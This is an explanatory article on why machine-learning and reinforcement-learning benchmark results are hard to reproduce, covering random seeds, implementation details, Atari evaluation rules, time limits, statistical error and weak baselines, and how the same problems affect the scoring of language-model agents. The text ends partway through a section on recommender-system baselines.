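# Reproducibility failures in machine learning and reinforcement learning, and their return in the evaluation of AI agents

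## How a benchmark score is made and what reproducing it means

Reproducibility is the ability to obtain a published result again. In machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, the result is usually a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a way to score them, used to compare different systems. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects, and a system has to fix each problem by changing the project's code. A system's headline score is the single number that a paper or public leaderboard reports for it. Researchers and companies use these scores to choose methods and products, but the scores are often surprisingly hard to reproduce.

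Many well-documented difficulties come from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives an observation, such as the joint angles of a simulated robot, and picks an action, such as a force on each joint. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, which might increase with the robot's forward speed. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, such as when the robot falls over or reaches a step limit. The usual score is the sum of the rewards in an episode, averaged over many episodes, and training adjusts the policy to increase this sum.

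An agent is a system that acts over many steps in an environment. Most current agents are language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, that call tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, adds that an agent runs in a loop and works out for itself how to accomplish its task. The terms of reinforcement learning also apply to these agents. A tool call is an action, the text the tool returns is an observation, and the reward is often a single 1 or 0 at the end.

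### From one task to a published number

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, contains an invented task that helps show how a benchmark score is made. The agent has to fix a flaw in login code that lets users in when they leave the password field empty. The task consists of a description of the flaw, the code and the criteria for success. At their simplest, the criteria are two tests, which check that the login rejects an empty password and a missing one.

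A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is the code around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and determines when it stops. It sends the model the task and a list of tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests). The model outputs a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and sends back the result, and the loop repeats. The same model can get quite different results with different scaffolds. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

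The agent works inside an environment, for coding tasks usually a container: an isolated system in which it can run programs without touching anything else. The evaluator sets how much memory the container has and how long the agent may work. The harness is the software that runs the evaluation as a whole. It starts the tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and adds up the results. (Some writers, Anthropic's among them, also call the scaffold an "agent harness", which causes a fair amount of confusion.)

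A rollout is the record of one attempt at one task: the observations, the actions, the timings and how the attempt ended. The agent may announce that it has finished, or it may reach a limit on steps or time. An attempt can also end in an infrastructure failure, when a machine, container, network or service breaks regardless of what the agent did. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that in interactive benchmarks the grader runs only once an attempt has formally ended. Harnesses usually store a missing grade as a failure, so an attempt that never formally ends can be recorded as a failure even if the agent completed the task.

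The grader is the script, test suite or judging model that decides whether a rollout succeeded. For the login task, it runs the two tests on the repaired code. A grader need not rely on the agent's account. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader can check the airline's database for the reservation.

Graders can have bugs. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce the computations of scientific papers. A researcher at the company then found several faults, including a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because the scaffold changed too, it is unclear from the two scores how much of the rise came from fixing the grader.

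A benchmark also needs a rule for attempts that produced nothing to grade. Epoch AI has used two. When it compared the companies that host open models, it retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. This made sense because the comparison was partly measuring how reliable the hosts were. For the scores on its public website, it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a number, except in pathological cases. That rule also suits its purpose, but scores produced under the two rules measure different things.

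The last step is averaging. With one attempt per task, the score is the share of tasks solved. With several attempts, it can be the average success rate, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, or the chance that all of them do. For an agent that solves a task 75% of the time and makes three independent attempts, these are 75%, about 98% (1 − 0.25³), and about 42% (0.75³). A developer who needs one working solution may care about the 98%, while a company that puts the agent in front of customers should look at the 42%.

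*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) uses the term "reporting rule" for the whole procedure that turns a set of rollouts into one published number, including the grader, the treatment of failures and the averaging.

### Which attempts count

How a benchmark treats failures can change the denominator of the success rate, which is the number of attempts counted. Suppose agent A attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50, fails 30, crashes on 10 and runs out of time on 10. Agent B attempts the same tasks and solves 54, fails 42, crashes on 2 and runs out of time on 2.

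| Attempts left out | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 100 = 50% | 54 of 100 = 54% |
| Crashes | 50 of 90 = 55.6% | 54 of 98 = 55.1% |
| Crashes and timeouts | 50 of 80 = 62.5% | 54 of 96 = 56.3% |

Agent A's score varies by up to 12.5 points, and Agent A overtakes Agent B when crashes are excluded, even though neither agent's behavior has changed.

Leaving out crashes is defensible if they strike at random, because a crash caused by something like a power cut is unrelated to the agent's ability. But a container can also crash because the agent's own program used up its memory. Even with random crashes, the 55.6% is an estimate that assumes Agent A would have solved the crashed tasks at the same rate as the others. Rerunning those 10 tasks could put its score out of 100 anywhere from 50% to 60%. Leaving out timeouts is harder to defend, since an agent that stalls on every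 hard task would then look better than one that tries and fails.

Large companies also publish scores based on only part of a benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477 tasks, its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

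### Four ways to check a result

If Agent A's developers publish a score of 62.5% along with their code, a second team that runs the code may well get 62.5% too. Whether this team has "reproduced" the result depends on the definition. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for work with the original data and code, and "replicability" for work with new data. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) uses "robustness" for running newly written code on the same data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) calls the same activity "replicability" when a different team does it. Because the labels are inconsistent, it helps to describe what the checking team does.

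Re-running the same code shows that the files are complete and that they produced the reported score. It requires control of the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or evaluation run. Even then, the output may differ. Raff and colleagues point to small numerical differences across hardware and software. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a hosted language model's answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from the choice of words, for instance because of how the host batches requests. The larger weakness is that re-running the code reproduces any bug in it along with the score.

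Re-implementing the method from the paper guards against that. The second team writes its own code and checks whether the description leads to a similar result. Pineau and colleagues see significant value in this because mistakes in research code are common. A mismatch is hard to interpret, though, because the paper may have omitted a detail or either team may have made an error.

A team can also test whether a conclusion, such as that one method is better than another, holds under reasonable changes. The exact score matters less here than the conclusion. The team changes the seed, the wording of the prompt or the selection of tasks and checks whether the same method still wins. A result can reproduce exactly in a re-run and still fail this test. If a method wins only with seed 7, everyone who uses seed 7 will see it win. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and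 Vincent, 2019) makes the general point that findings can fail to reproduce even when the methods behind them are reproducible.

Agents make a fourth check possible, called re-grading, which means scoring saved rollouts with a different grader or rule without running the agent again. The agent's behavior stays fixed, so any change in the score comes from the new grader or rule. Masters and colleagues did this with MLE-Bench, on which agents enter machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. The same archived entries scored 34.2% when a pass meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% when only a gold medal counted. Re-grading also takes far fewer resources than a new run of a long agent task. A new run needs the original model, tools and settings, some of which may no longer exist.

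Re-grading requires sufficiently detailed saved rollouts, because a file with only the final answers cannot show whether the agent made a forbidden tool call on the way. The International Network advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, along with the model version, host, exact code version and all settings. Re-grading also cannot show what an agent would have done with another hour or a different scaffold. Liu treats every re-grade as a new measurement with its own possible errors, since the new grading code has to read the old files correctly.

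### Random and systematic error

All these checks require judging how large a disagreement must be to be meaningful, since some of it is due to chance. If a benchmark's *n* tasks are independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks, and an agent solves a share *p* of them, the standard error, or typical size of the chance deviation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 50% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or about 2.2 percentage points. In about 95 of 100 such tests, the score would fall within two standard errors, 4.4 points, of the agent's true success rate. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error would halve to 1.1 points.

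Comparing two agents adds a second source of chance. If their errors are independent, the difference between two scores near 50% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so a lead of 2 points is weak evidence that one agent is better. Comparing them task by task is usually more precise, because agents tend to fail the same hard tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the statistics for evaluations of this kind. Scores on smaller benchmarks are noisier. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of the same implementation varied about as much.

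A systematic error pushes the score in the same direction every time. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects a tenth of all correct solutions. An agent that truly solves 50% of tasks will then score about 45%, whether the test has 500 tasks or 50,000. The larger test shrinks the standard error to 0.2 points but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged. If the error affects all agents equally, the ranking may still be right. If the grader rejects only solutions that one scaffold formats differently, the ranking is wrong too, and the error bars don't reflect this. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* puts simple confidence intervals for coding benchmarks at 1 to 2 points and stresses that the effects of hardware settings are additional.

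Systematic differences between scores come from mistakes or from legitimate choices that nobody wrote down, mainly in four places. Grading scripts determine which answers count as correct, down to the number of decimals. Failure handling determines whether a crashed attempt lowers the score or is left out of the denominator. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories and found none that reported the number of failed runs beside the headline score. Time limits determine how much work an agent can do before the harness stops it, and timers determine which part of a computation counts in a claim about speed. Loss calculations, which define the quantity that training tries to minimize, determine how strongly each rollout changes the model, so two implementations of a training method with the same name can produce different models from the same rollouts.

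## Deep reinforcement learning: random seeds, code and episode limits

Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning with neural networks. One network serves as the policy, and often a second one predicts future reward. Researchers in this field ran into the problem of unstated choices early, and much of the evidence comes from simulated robots. Researchers routinely test new training algorithms on Hopper and Half-Cheetah, two tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot has to run forward as fast as it can.

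### Random seeds

Islam, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, studied two algorithms on these tasks. TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far the policy may move in one update. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns from a stored pool of past experience. Many papers used the two as baselines, the established methods that a new method has to beat. After tuning the settings, they trained each algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, among other things, the network's starting weights and the random actions it tries. They then split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group.

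For TRPO on Half-Cheetah, the two averages looked like the learning curves of two different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside each group, gave *t* = −9.09 and *p* = 0.0016, averaged over the course of training. The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. On Hopper the same procedure gave *p* = 0.18, so there was no clear gap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017), the better-known paper from the same group, reports the same *t* and *p* for Half-Cheetah. The two papers apparently describe the same experiment, so they should count as one piece of evidence on this point.

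There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will put most of the good runs on one side. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often such chance differences appear statistically significant. They took 42 scores from repeated training of one version of DDPG, then repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference. Every significant result was a false alarm, because all the scores came from the same algorithm. With five runs per group, a standard test (Welch's *t*-test) gave slightly more false alarms than the 5% it is supposed to allow. A test based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, gave about 10%. In one example, DDPG scored significantly higher than an identical copy of itself on Half-Cheetah (*p* = 0.031).

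Few seeds also make it easy to miss a real improvement. Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG that explore in different ways. Over five seeds each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test divides the gap by its standard error:

*t* = (4,905 − 3,523) / √(1,341²/5 + 990²/5) = 1,382 / 745 ≈ 1.85

This corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.1, which is not significant by the usual standard. If the 39% improvement is real and these standard deviations are right, a comparison with five seeds has a 51% chance of missing it. With ten seeds the chance drops to 19%, and when the team ran ten seeds, the difference was significant.

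The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the performance gap between algorithms and how much the runs vary. That variation is hard to estimate from a small pilot study. In one calculation, a researcher who underestimates the standard deviation by 40%, which can easily happen with a pilot of five runs, would use 7 seeds per algorithm when 17 are needed. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more seeds than the formula gives, and a stricter significance threshold than 0.05.

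Henderson and colleagues list the number of runs in seven papers. Five averaged their results over three to nine runs, and the other two reported only their best few. Reporting only the best runs is worse than using too few, because it always pushes the score upward. Islam and colleagues found code in several known codebases that searches for the best random seed.

### One algorithm in several codebases

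More seeds don't help if two teams use different implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues took public implementations of TRPO and DDPG, matched their nominal settings as far as possible, and trained each with five seeds on two million steps of experience. The table shows the average final scores with standard errors.

| Algorithm and codebase | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|
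| TRPO, original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 ± 459 | 4,198 ± 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 ± 155 | 2,771 ± 535 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1,573 ± 385 |

On Half-Cheetah, the original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as the version in OpenAI Baselines, a widely used collection of implementations. On Hopper, the Baselines version scored slightly higher. The choice of codebase also affects comparisons between algorithms. On Half-Cheetah, DDPG beats TRPO by about 4,000 points if both come from OpenAI Baselines. If DDPG comes from rllab and TRPO from the original code, TRPO is ahead by a few hundred points, which is within the noise.

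The table compares whole software packages, so it can't show which difference between them affected the results. The rllab version of TRPO predicts future reward with a linear function instead of a neural network, and in at least one of the comparisons the codebases also used different batch sizes (the amount of experience behind each update). The comparison is still relevant to someone who downloads a baseline and reports its score, because they use the whole package.

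Settings that papers do mention can have equally large effects. When Henderson and colleagues enlarged the policy network of an algorithm called PPO from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units, a size other papers had used, the Hopper score fell from 2,790 to 61. The larger network would probably have done better if other settings had been retuned, since its updates changed the policy about 33 times as much on average. But a researcher who runs a baseline with an unsuitable network size and doesn't retune it will find it very easy to beat.

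### What separated PPO from TRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) became one of the most popular algorithms in the field, and it is a good case for asking where an improvement comes from. Like TRPO, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Both algorithms need to keep each update small, because experience collected with the old policy says little about a very different new one. TRPO puts a limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old policy and the new. PPO uses a cheaper method. For each action *a* in situation *s*, it computes the ratio

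ρ = π_new(*a*|*s*) / π_old(*a*|*s*)

and maximizes the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

where *A*, the advantage, is how much better the action did than expected, and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time. Raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further brings no extra gain.

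PPO scored higher than TRPO, and many people credited its clipped objective. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared the PPO paper with the OpenAI Baselines code and found nine details that the paper hardly described or left out. The code divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread and clips them to a fixed range. It also normalizes and clips observations. It initializes the networks with random orthogonal matrices, uses tanh as the activation function, lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks, and caps the size of the gradient. It also clips the loss for the network that predicts future reward. Almost all of these details could be added to TRPO just as easily.

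The team could test only four details in every combination: the clipped prediction loss, the reward scaling, the initialization and the falling learning rate. This gave 16 versions of PPO. They chose the best learning rate for each version, then trained it with five seeds on two walking tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d. Reward scaling, initialization and the falling learning rate each had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest scores only with all three.

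They then crossed the two update rules with the presence or absence of the details, training at least 80 agents for each number below.

| Update rule and code details | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

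The usual comparison is between the top and bottom rows. On Hopper, PPO leads TRPO by 470 points. Adding the details to TRPO gains 423 points, or 90% of that lead, while changing only the update rule gains 99 points, or 21%. The update rule therefore accounts for roughly 10% to 20% of PPO's advantage on this task, depending on which change comes first. On Walker2d, changing the rule alone gains nothing, but PPO keeps about half of its lead when both algorithms have the details. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats the full PPO by 224 points.

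Engstrom and colleagues conclude that implementation details matter more than the choice of algorithm, and the results on all three tasks fit this conclusion. Their claim that the core algorithm does not seem to have a significant impact once the details are held fixed is too strong. On Humanoid, the 95% confidence intervals for the two full versions are far apart (785 to 827 for PPO and 979 to 1,083 for TRPO). This comparison somewhat favors TRPO, because the team searched for the best set of details for it and added a schedule for its KL limit.

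They also removed the clipping from PPO and searched again for good settings. The unclipped version matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid, came close on Hopper and fell behind on Walker2d. Clipping may not keep updates small, because the old and new policies are identical at the start of each update. Every ratio is then 1, so clipping does not limit the size of the first step. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clipping limit.

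*How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020) found similar effects on a different set of simulated tasks, with ten seeds per algorithm. In some environments, PPO made no progress unless it had both a falling learning rate and normalized advantages. Normalizing observations helped TRPO but hurt TD3, a successor of DDPG, so an implementation detail that helps one algorithm may hurt another. The same problem recurred with GRPO, a relative of PPO for training language models, when codebases averaged its loss in different ways.

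### Atari games and the rules of play

Atari researchers often use the same program, the Arcade Learning Environment, but different rules of play. The program runs about 60 Atari 2600 games, and an agent usually sees only the screen. The environment became a standard benchmark after DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm from 2015, reached human-level scores on many of the games.

In the original environment, each game begins in the same state and the same sequence of joystick moves always leads to the same result, so an agent can score well by memorizing moves without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* with an algorithm called the Brute, which mostly repeats the best sequence of moves it has found so far. On Asterix it scored 6,909, about twice DQN's 3,501. They then added "sticky actions", which give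 the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN still got 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from twice DQN's to about a fifth of it.

Other researchers had tried to prevent memorization by varying the start. Some let the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, and others started it from positions in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues argue that neither method is enough, because everything after the start is still predictable and methods like the Brute still do well. Random waiting has no effect in Freeway. Starting from a human's position can also change the highest possible score. For example, an agent that enters a game of Pong late can no longer score all 21 points.

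Researchers have also differed on when an episode ends. In many games the player has several lives. The DQN team ended training episodes at the first lost life, but let the agent play until the game was over when they measured its score. Others used the end of the game in both training and evaluation. Ending an episode at a lost life signals to the agent that dying is bad, which may give it an unfair advantage, but Machado and colleagues cite work in which it made performance worse. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over.

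Many papers also reported the score of the best policy found during training. On average, this overstates the agent's ability, even if nobody cheats. If an agent's ability stays constant over ten evaluations with normally distributed noise, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true ability. Machado and colleagues recommend instead reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes before each of several fixed points in training.

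Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, tested what such rules did to Rainbow, an algorithm that combines six improvements to DQN. To compare games with different scoring systems, they used a normalized score:

100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

They used the world record in each game as the human score. Earlier papers had used a much weaker human player, and on that scale Rainbow's median over all games was about 200%. Measured against world records, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20%. When the team retrained it with sticky actions, all 18 joystick moves and no information about lost lives, the median was 2.61%. This drop of 1.59 percentage points is almost as large as the gap of about 1.8 points between Rainbow and DQN under matching rules.

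This comparison changes several rules together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. It also involves a new implementation of Rainbow and a different way of reporting scores, and the team could afford only one seed for most of the games. For 14 games they ran five seeds, and the median varied by only about 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. (The low percentages are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists medians of roughly 25% to 51% for later agents on the world-record scale.)

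Machado and colleagues left open how long a game may last. They stopped games after 5 minutes, while most recent papers allowed 30. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies and collects points at a steady rate, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. Toromanoff and colleagues measured the effect across 58 games for Rainbow and for Rainbow-IQN, their improved version.

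| Time limit | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.86% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.09% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.54% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN scores higher than Rainbow in every row. But its median at 5 minutes is the same as Rainbow's at 30 minutes, so comparing those two results would show no improvement. Comparing Rainbow-IQN at 30 minutes with Rainbow at no limit would even put Rainbow slightly ahead. Such mistakes do happen. For example, Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the best published score on Atlantis, 2,311,815 for PPO, seems impossible to reach in 30 minutes.

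A short limit can also hide differences between agents, because all those that survive until time runs out get about the same score, however well they play. Removing the limit causes other problems. The console emulator has bugs, and in BattleZone a game sometimes froze and had not ended even after 20 hours of random moves. The team therefore stopped a game only after 5 minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours of play. In Asterix, the score resets to zero when it reaches a million points, so an excellent player can finish with a lower score than a weaker one.

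### When the clock ends an episode

Time limits also affect learning. Most of these algorithms estimate the value of a situation, which is the sum of the rewards that will follow it, with later rewards counting for less. They update the estimate from one step to the next. If the agent receives reward *r* and arrives in situation *s*′, the new target for the previous situation is

- *r*, if the episode really ended there
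- *r* + γ*v*(*s*′), if it goes on

where *v*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the new situation and γ, the discount factor, is a number such as 0.99. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is called bootstrapping. (It has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap.)

Suppose a robot is walking well and earns 3 points per step. With γ = 0.99, the value of walking is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. If the robot falls, it earns no more reward, so the correct target for the last step is 3. If a timer stops the simulation while the robot is walking, the correct target is 3 + 0.99 × 300 = 300. A program that treats the timeout as a fall uses 3 instead. It then gives the same posture a target of usually 300 but sometimes 3, and learns a value in between.

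*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the right way to handle a time limit depends on the task. If the goal is to keep walking indefinitely, and the limit only serves to provide varied experience, the algorithm should still count the reward expected after a timeout. If the task really lasts for a fixed time, reward after the limit should not count, but the agent needs to know how much time is left, because otherwise two situations that look identical to it can have different values.

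They tested both corrections with PPO, using the same ten seeds. In one version of Hopper, the robot trained for only 200 steps at a time, but with correct handling of timeouts it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another version, a 300-step limit was part of the task, and an agent that knew the remaining time learned to throw itself forward at the last moment. This gets a better score in a 300-step test but would work badly over a longer period. The score therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants the agent to keep going indefinitely or to do as well as possible within a fixed time. The same choice affects language-model agents with time limits.

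Mishandling timeouts can also lead researchers to blame something else for poor learning. Zhang and Sutton reported in 2017 that storing too much past experience can seriously harm learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the effect in one of the original tasks, a small grid in which the agent has 200 steps to find a goal. When they corrected the treatment of timeouts, learning became much faster, and the amount of stored experience made almost no difference. They repeated only one task, so this doesn't refute the original finding in general, but in that task most of the harm came from how the program handled timeouts.

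### The variability of a single trained agent

Training with a new seed produces a new agent, but even a single trained agent can play well in one game and badly in the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms from OpenAI Baselines on five Atari games with ten seeds each. Each trained agent then played 100 games without further learning.

PPO averaged 209.3 on Breakout with a standard error of 3.2. The small standard error means only that the average was estimated precisely; individual scores covered almost the whole range possible on the first level. If the standard error comes from all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of individual scores is 3.2 × √1,000, or about 100 points. On Q*bert, an algorithm called A2C averaged 2,425, but its scores formed two separate clusters, and scores near the average were among the rarest.

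In Space Invaders the clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues combined the scores of all ten agents, so in that game much of the variation was between seeds. A thousand games played by ten agents are still only ten samples of the training process. Playing more games takes little compute compared with more training, but it gives a better picture of those ten agents and little information about what an eleventh seed would produce. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of scores for several seeds.

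### Averages over many games

Most Atari papers reduce dozens of games to one number. In a plain average, a game in which the agent scores fifty times as much as a human can outweigh all the others. Many papers therefore average the runs for each game and report the median of those averages. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, explain why the median is also a poor summary when there are only a few runs. They use Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits training to about two hours of play per game. The median is the average of the 13th and 14th scores in order, so an agent could fail completely at nearly half of the games without changing it.

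They propose the interquartile mean, which pools the normalized scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on each of 26 games, about 65 of the 130 scores enter the average. One extreme game can no longer dominate the result, which also varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does. However, changes within the top or bottom quarter don't count, so an agent that makes its first small progress on the hardest games may get no credit for it.

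To express uncertainty, they use a stratified bootstrap. For each game, a program randomly draws as many runs as there were originally, with repeats allowed. It then recalculates the interquartile mean, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Colas and colleagues had warned against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, but they were comparing algorithms on a single task. Pooling many games gives the bootstrap more data, but the range still can't reflect a rare kind of failure that doesn't occur in any of the runs.

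Agarwal and colleagues tested these ideas by running several algorithms 100 times per game. They found that a fuller analysis often did not support conclusions drawn from single numbers based on a few runs. Two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, had reported gains over a version of Rainbow designed for short training. Unusual scoring procedures, such as taking a maximum where other papers took an average, could explain most of these gains. Agarwal and colleagues also found discrepancies in published comparisons on the full Atari benchmark and on two other popular collections of tasks.

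### Is sensitivity an error?

Much of this variation is arguably real. If an algorithm learns to walk with six seeds and falls over with four, that is a property of the algorithm, and better evaluation will not remove it. Clary and colleagues similarly criticize the word "instability" because it suggests that something has gone wrong, whereas they see variability as simply how these agents behave.

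Reinforcement learning is sensitive to random seeds because an agent produces its own training data. A small difference in early experience changes the policy, which then collects different experience, and the difference grows. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) built a version of DQN's training method in which they could control every source of randomness. With everything fixed, separate runs on the same machine ended with identical networks. They then let one source vary at a time, such as the starting weights, the exploratory moves or the tiny numerical differences in calculations on a graphics processor. A single source could substantially change performance on Breakout. Fixing every seed makes a run repeatable, which is useful for finding bugs, but it doesn't make the algorithm less sensitive to randomness.

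The objection is therefore right about random seeds, and it is a reason to publish more than an average. Someone who can train only once needs to know that four of the ten runs failed. The evaluation is flawed when a paper leaves out the failures or treats a lucky group of five runs as evidence that a method is better.

The objection is weaker for the other cases. Someone who uses Rainbow for a new problem will still see its results vary between seeds, but the 30-minute limit on Atlantis and the score counter that jumps back to zero are parts of the measurement that they will not encounter. Code details are harder to classify. Reward scaling changes what PPO learns, so it is reasonable to call it part of the algorithm. But then a fair comparison has to either give TRPO the same scaling or present the scaling as one of PPO's contributions. Giving TRPO the same scaling reduces PPO's lead on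 Hopper from 470 points to 47.

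## Failed replications in machine learning and the conference reforms

Most machine learning outside reinforcement learning starts from a fixed dataset, so its results should be easier to reproduce. Several teams still had trouble reproducing published results in these areas, often for reasons unrelated to random seeds.

### Re-implementing 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to re-implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. Raff wrote new code for each method without looking at the original code, and counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up. By this standard, 162 papers (63.5%) succeeded. The standard was fairly lenient, since a claimed 700-fold speedup passed if the new code achieved 300-fold.

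Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were related to success. Readability had the strongest relationship, but Raff measured it by how many readings a paper needed before the implementation was complete, so a paper that was hard to implement would tend to get a low score anyway. Whether the paper specified its hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate) also mattered. The year of publication didn't matter, so these papers provide no evidence that the problem is recent. The release of code didn't matter either (*p* = 0.213), which is less surprising given that Raff never used that code.

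Pineau and colleagues also cite Raff's finding that 85% of the attempts succeeded when the original authors helped, but only 4% did when the authors didn't reply. This suggests that many papers leave out something their authors know. But authors who trust their results may also be more willing to answer emails. Raff chose the papers by personal interest, so his overall success rate of 63.5% is not an estimate for the whole field.

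### Weak baselines and tuning on test data

A paper can pass a test like Raff's and still mislead, because its new method may have beaten only badly tuned competitors. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) looked for this problem in research on recommender systems, which predict the films, products or articles a person will like. They collected 18 papers from four leading conferences that used deep learning to produce ranked lists of recommendations. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could get working code and at least one dataset with its split into training and test data. Only 7 papers (39%) qualified. This figure can't be compared with Raff's, because his test didn't require the original code.

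They then reran the seven methods alongside simple, carefully tuned baselines. One baseline recommends items similar to those the user already liked, and another recommends the most popular items to everybody. Six of the seven deep learning methods often lost to simple baselines like these. On a dataset called Epinions, the popularity list had the right item among its first five in 54% of test cases, against 42% for a neural method called CMN. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, clearly beat the simple baselines, but on Netflix data it barely beat a well-tuned linear model from 2011 on one measure. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches.

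Most of the original papers gave too little information about how the baselines were tuned. Weak baselines also spread to later papers. Several of these compared their results with a neural method called NCF, although simple methods beat it on one of its two datasets and a linear model beat it on the other.

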